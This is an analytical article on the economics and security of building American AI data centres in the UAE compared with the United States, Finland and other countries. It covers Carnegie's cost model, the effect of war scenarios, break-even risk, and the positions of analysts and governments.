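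The company in Ohio might not have used the chip, however. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's biggest problem is a shortage of power, not a surplus of chips. If a chip earns money for four years and its American buyer has to store it for the first year while waiting for a grid connection, the buyer loses at least a quarter of the chip's earnings, and probably more, because newer chips push down the price of computing. A site in Abu Dhabi with power available could use the chip straight away, and the United States would then lose very little by exporting it.

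The amount of computing power at stake in the UAE is moderate. If the country imported all 500,000 chips a year in the preliminary deal of May 2025, and all were GB300s, they would make up about 6 percent of expected world sales of computing power in 2026. American companies would still own or use four fifths of these chips. The other fifth, about 1 percent of world sales, would go to G42, and the United States would neither host nor use those chips.

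A shortage also raises prices. OpenAI can outbid most competitors for a scarce chip, but a university or a small company may have to do without. Higher sales give TSMC and the memory makers a reason to expand, which will eventually increase supply, but new leading-edge factories take years to build. Until then, how much exports hurt American buyers depends mainly on how many of them have chips they cannot plug in.

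### Carnegie's model of a 100-megawatt data centre

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to compare the value of the same data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The data centre uses 100 megawatts, contains racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips and belongs to a hyperscaler that pays for it with its own cash.

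The researchers start with the cost of the chips, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, then estimate how long each country takes to bring the site into operation. They assume that from that date customers rent the chips at an initial $10 an hour, a price that falls as newer chips appear, and use them 70 percent of the time. They then subtract electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. They average the results for a site that runs on its own gas turbines until the grid connection arrives and a site that waits for the grid.

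The model discounts future money by 6 percent a year, after adjusting for inflation, so $1.06 next year is worth $1 today. It covers twelve years and then adds a final value for the business equal to eight times its average annual earnings.

The estimated life-cycle value for the United States is about $10 billion. A one-year delay reduces this by about $550 million, or 5.5 percent, more than any other change the researchers tested.

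| Change to the American site | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| A hot climate instead of Finland's | $60 million |

The UAE ranks first of the ten countries, about 3.5 percent ahead of the second-placed United States. A typical large site takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States, compared with 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Judging by the cost of a three-month delay, the two-month difference accounts for only about a third of the UAE's lead over the United States, and taxes and other costs presumably account for the rest.

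The UAE's small lead over the United States can easily disappear. The United States would overtake the UAE if the typical American project took nine months less, but would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if it took a year longer.

### The war scenarios

The main ranking ignores the war with Iran. The researchers tested its possible effects in two additional scenarios, which they describe as highly uncertain.

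| Scenario | Delay in the UAE | Extra construction cost, excluding chips and servers | War insurance per year, as a share of capital cost | UAE compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% ahead |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% behind |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% behind, in sixth place |

The insurance figures look low, because by April 2026 cover in the Gulf actually cost 5 percent of the insured value a year, five times the rate in the long-war scenario. A 100-megawatt site with about 50,000 chips would cost roughly $5 billion to build, assuming the rack price used above and that computing equipment makes up 80 percent of the total. Fully insuring that site for a year at the April price, if the owner could get cover, would cost $250 million, while the UAE's entire advantage is worth about $350 million.

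Construction seems to have gone better than in the long-war scenario, since the first two buildings of Stargate UAE were ready about 19 months after the presidents announced the campus. The war may therefore have slowed building less than the researchers feared and raised the price of risk much more.

### Weak assumptions in the model

In their model, the researchers assume that a data centre earns the same revenue in every country. A 5 percent increase in revenue raises the life-cycle value by about 8.5 percent, so a revenue difference of only 2 percent would cancel the UAE's lead. The researchers found that cloud prices for an older generation of chips were within a 10 percent band in most of the ten countries, but 23 percent higher in South Korea. Differences within that band are large enough to change the ranking.

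The 6 percent discount rate is realistic for a company like Microsoft, which can raise money cheaply. A neocloud pays more for capital, so a delay would cost it more. Lenders are also likely to charge more for a project within range of Iranian drones than for one in Canada. A higher rate for the UAE alone would reduce or reverse its lead.

The researchers also assume that owners replace their chips every four years and that each new generation is about as profitable as the last. Nobody can know whether this will hold for the next twelve years. Finally, a 100-megawatt site is too small to train the most advanced models, and a country that can quickly find power for one may take much longer to find a gigawatt.

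Phillips-Robins and his co-authors acknowledge most of these problems and advise readers to trust the trends more than any single number. Their finding about delay is the most robust, because it follows from how much these sites earn each month, while the 3.5 percent lead is much less robust.

### How much extra risk would cancel the UAE's lead

A simple illustration shows how little risk the lead can offset. Suppose a data centre would be worth 100 in the United States and 103.5 in the UAE, and that choosing the UAE adds a chance *p* of losing everything. The two sites are equally attractive when:

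103.5 × (1 − *p*) = 100

This gives *p* = 3.4 percent, or less than 0.3 percent a year if spread evenly over twelve years. The United States is the better choice if the added chance of a total loss over the life of the site is higher than 3.4 percent.

The true threshold could be lower, because an owner that lost a new site would also lose the money it had spent building it. If that were $5 billion and nothing could replace it, the break-even chance would be about 2.3 percent. Allowing for later losses raises the threshold again, because an owner that lost the site in the tenth year rather than the first would already have earned most of its return.

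War insurance prices give a rough estimate of the odds. The pre-war price of 0.25 percent a year was slightly below the break-even rate, while the April price was far above it. Such prices overstate the danger, but probably by less than a factor of ten. On these numbers, the UAE's lead could outweigh the risks insurers saw in 2025, but not those they saw in spring 2026.

The break-even chance also depends on the alternative. If a local lawsuit delayed the American site by a year, the site's value would fall to 94.5 and the break-even chance would rise to 8.7 percent. A company with no prospect of getting power in the United States may therefore reasonably accept a risk in Abu Dhabi that a company with a site ready in Texas should refuse.

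### Harms and benefits the owner doesn't count

The break-even includes only the owner's gains and losses. If someone stole a model's weights from the site, the developer would lose some sales, but the thief might use the model to attack hospitals or power companies unconnected to the developer. If an employee helped divert chips to the Chinese army, the data-centre company might pay a fine, while the United States and its allies would face a stronger opponent. Taxpayers would pay for any missiles used to defend the building.

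If the theft of a model would do $20 billion of harm to other people, and training it in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas raises the chance of theft by two percentage points, then training it there adds $400 million of expected harm. That is more than the $350 million the owner gains from the UAE's lead, so a company could make a sound commercial decision that leaves the public worse off. The figures for the harm and the added chance of theft are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either.

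Supporters of exports are right that a purely commercial calculation also leaves out some benefits. If hosting a data centre leads a country to remove Huawei equipment or share intelligence about smugglers, the United States benefits but the company earns nothing extra. An ally with its own compute may also be more willing to help in a crisis.

Governments can make companies take public harms into account by attaching security conditions to licences. A company that has to pay for vetted staff, sealed racks and independent inspections in Abu Dhabi will build there only if the site is still worth it. Trump's proposed tax is much cruder, because it would apply equally to a site in Finland and one within range of Iranian drones, and to well-protected and poorly protected buildings.

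### Where the analysts and governments disagree

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to ban American data centres abroad. The main disagreements are about who may own them, what work may be done in them and how much of that work should be done in the Gulf.

Egan argues that the United States should help the UAE and Saudi Arabia build secure data centres, but make sure that neither overtakes it in AI compute. She would reserve frontier training, which produces the most capable models, for the United States and its closest allies, and names Australia and the United Kingdom as partners for it. She also recommends closer partnerships with Brazil and India. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since put Brazil on its list of five countries with a high risk of diversion, which will complicate a closer partnership with Brazil.

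Egan's line between frontier and lesser compute keeps moving. She cites research that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, so after two years a cluster can train a model that would once have needed eight times as much compute. A limit that keeps the UAE behind the United States will not stop it from training models as capable as today's best, and some of those may be dangerous even when better ones exist. Egan wrote in July 2025, eight months before Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf, so her paper could not consider the attacks.

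Phillips-Robins and colleagues would also work with the Gulf, but they warn against relying on it too much because of its ties to China, its governments' interest in AI for surveillance, and the danger of war. They would prefer a loose coalition of democracies that share the work, with Canada's hydroelectric power and Australia's solar power making up for shortages in the United States. Spreading out the sites would also prevent any single attack or hostile government from taking away much of the total computing capacity.

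The Gulf has room for several data-centre campuses as large as the 5-gigawatt one in Abu Dhabi, but it probably could not meet most of the world's demand. The Abu Dhabi campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at full power. Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, while AGSI quotes a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

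The democratic coalition's weakness is that its members build slowly. Germany and South Korea take nearly twice as long as the UAE to open a data centre. The European Union has signed Pax Silica, but it does not expect to choose the consortia for its own large AI sites until early 2027, according to EconoTimes. Unless these countries cut their delays, companies that join the coalition for political reasons will lose revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore prioritise faster permits and grid connections over subsidies.

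Brookings argues that governments should decide which work can go to which country, and under what conditions, after looking at the owner, the host's laws and the available protections, rather than accept or reject foreign data centres in general. It considers frontier development the most sensitive work, and counts inference used for research as part of it, along with training. AI companies now run models on a large scale to improve the next ones, so a data centre described as an inference site may still hold a company's most valuable secrets.

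The August 2026 paper sets out the questions, and Brookings plans to publish its framework for answering them over the following nine months. The project is funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres abroad. The approach is sensible, but officials must decide on licences now, and case-by-case review can become slow or political if nobody publishes the criteria.

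Congressional critics disagree about how much to tighten the rules. The April version of the AI Overwatch Act would still let trusted American companies build in most of the world, while Senator Warren wants the administration to reverse its chip sales to the UAE. The critics' best point is that BIS has loosened the rules for the UAE without publishing security standards for data centres there. Tighter rules would do harm if they left chips idle in the United States for lack of power, or persuaded friendly governments that American supply was unreliable.

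The Gulf governments want income from outside oil and gas, and offer land, power and quick decisions in return for chips. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) argues that they have become partners in the physical infrastructure of AI, and that Washington no longer values them only for oil, shipping lanes and military bases. The Gulf governments can also point out that the UAE kept building through a war and gave up Chinese partners at Washington's request. Abu Dhabi could reasonably consider it unfair to lose the promised chips because Iran attacked the country over its friendship with the United States, but the risk to the buildings would remain.

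### Abu Dhabi, Finland or Texas

Suppose an American developer has to decide where to run a model for local users and where to train its next frontier model. Nobody named here has addressed exactly these two decisions, but their general arguments lead to fairly clear answers.

| Position | Inference for local users | Training a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Egan | In all three places, with safeguards in Abu Dhabi | Texas, or one of the closest allies |
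| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | In all three places | Texas or Finland |
| Brookings | Depends on the owner, the host's laws and the protections | The same test, with more at stake |
| Congressional critics | In Abu Dhabi only under American control, or not at all | Texas |
| Gulf governments | Abu Dhabi, for the UAE and its neighbours | Abu Dhabi |

The case for building in Abu Dhabi is strongest for inference. An Emirati hospital generally has to keep its patients' data in the country, so it usually couldn't use a data centre in Texas. The developer could limit the damage from a theft by installing an older or smaller model, and a drone strike would interrupt a service without destroying months of training. The same reasoning supports building in Finland for Finnish users, although they could also use a data centre elsewhere in the European Union.

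Training doesn't need to be near local users, so Abu Dhabi needs an advantage in speed, money or power, and it doesn't clearly have one on speed. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, switched on its first phase in 13 months by one account in the Carnegie paper and 16 by another, at least eight months faster than the American average. That saving is close to or more than the nine months needed to put the United States ahead of the UAE in the model, even without a war. A frontier model's weights are also the most valuable thing a thief could take.

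Finland is a reasonable second choice. It ranks close behind the United States in the model, its cold climate reduces cooling costs, and developers can apply for several permits at once. Transmission lines are a bottleneck there too. Finland also faces some military risk because it shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, but it has belonged to NATO since 2023, and the UAE has no comparable defence guarantee.

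Texas could lose its advantage if its grid runs out of spare capacity or its residents turn against data centres, as people elsewhere have. A developer that then needed a gigawatt quickly might find enough power in Abu Dhabi but not in Finland. It could still train models and keep its newest weights at the smaller Finnish site, while renting capacity in Abu Dhabi for models whose loss would do it little harm.
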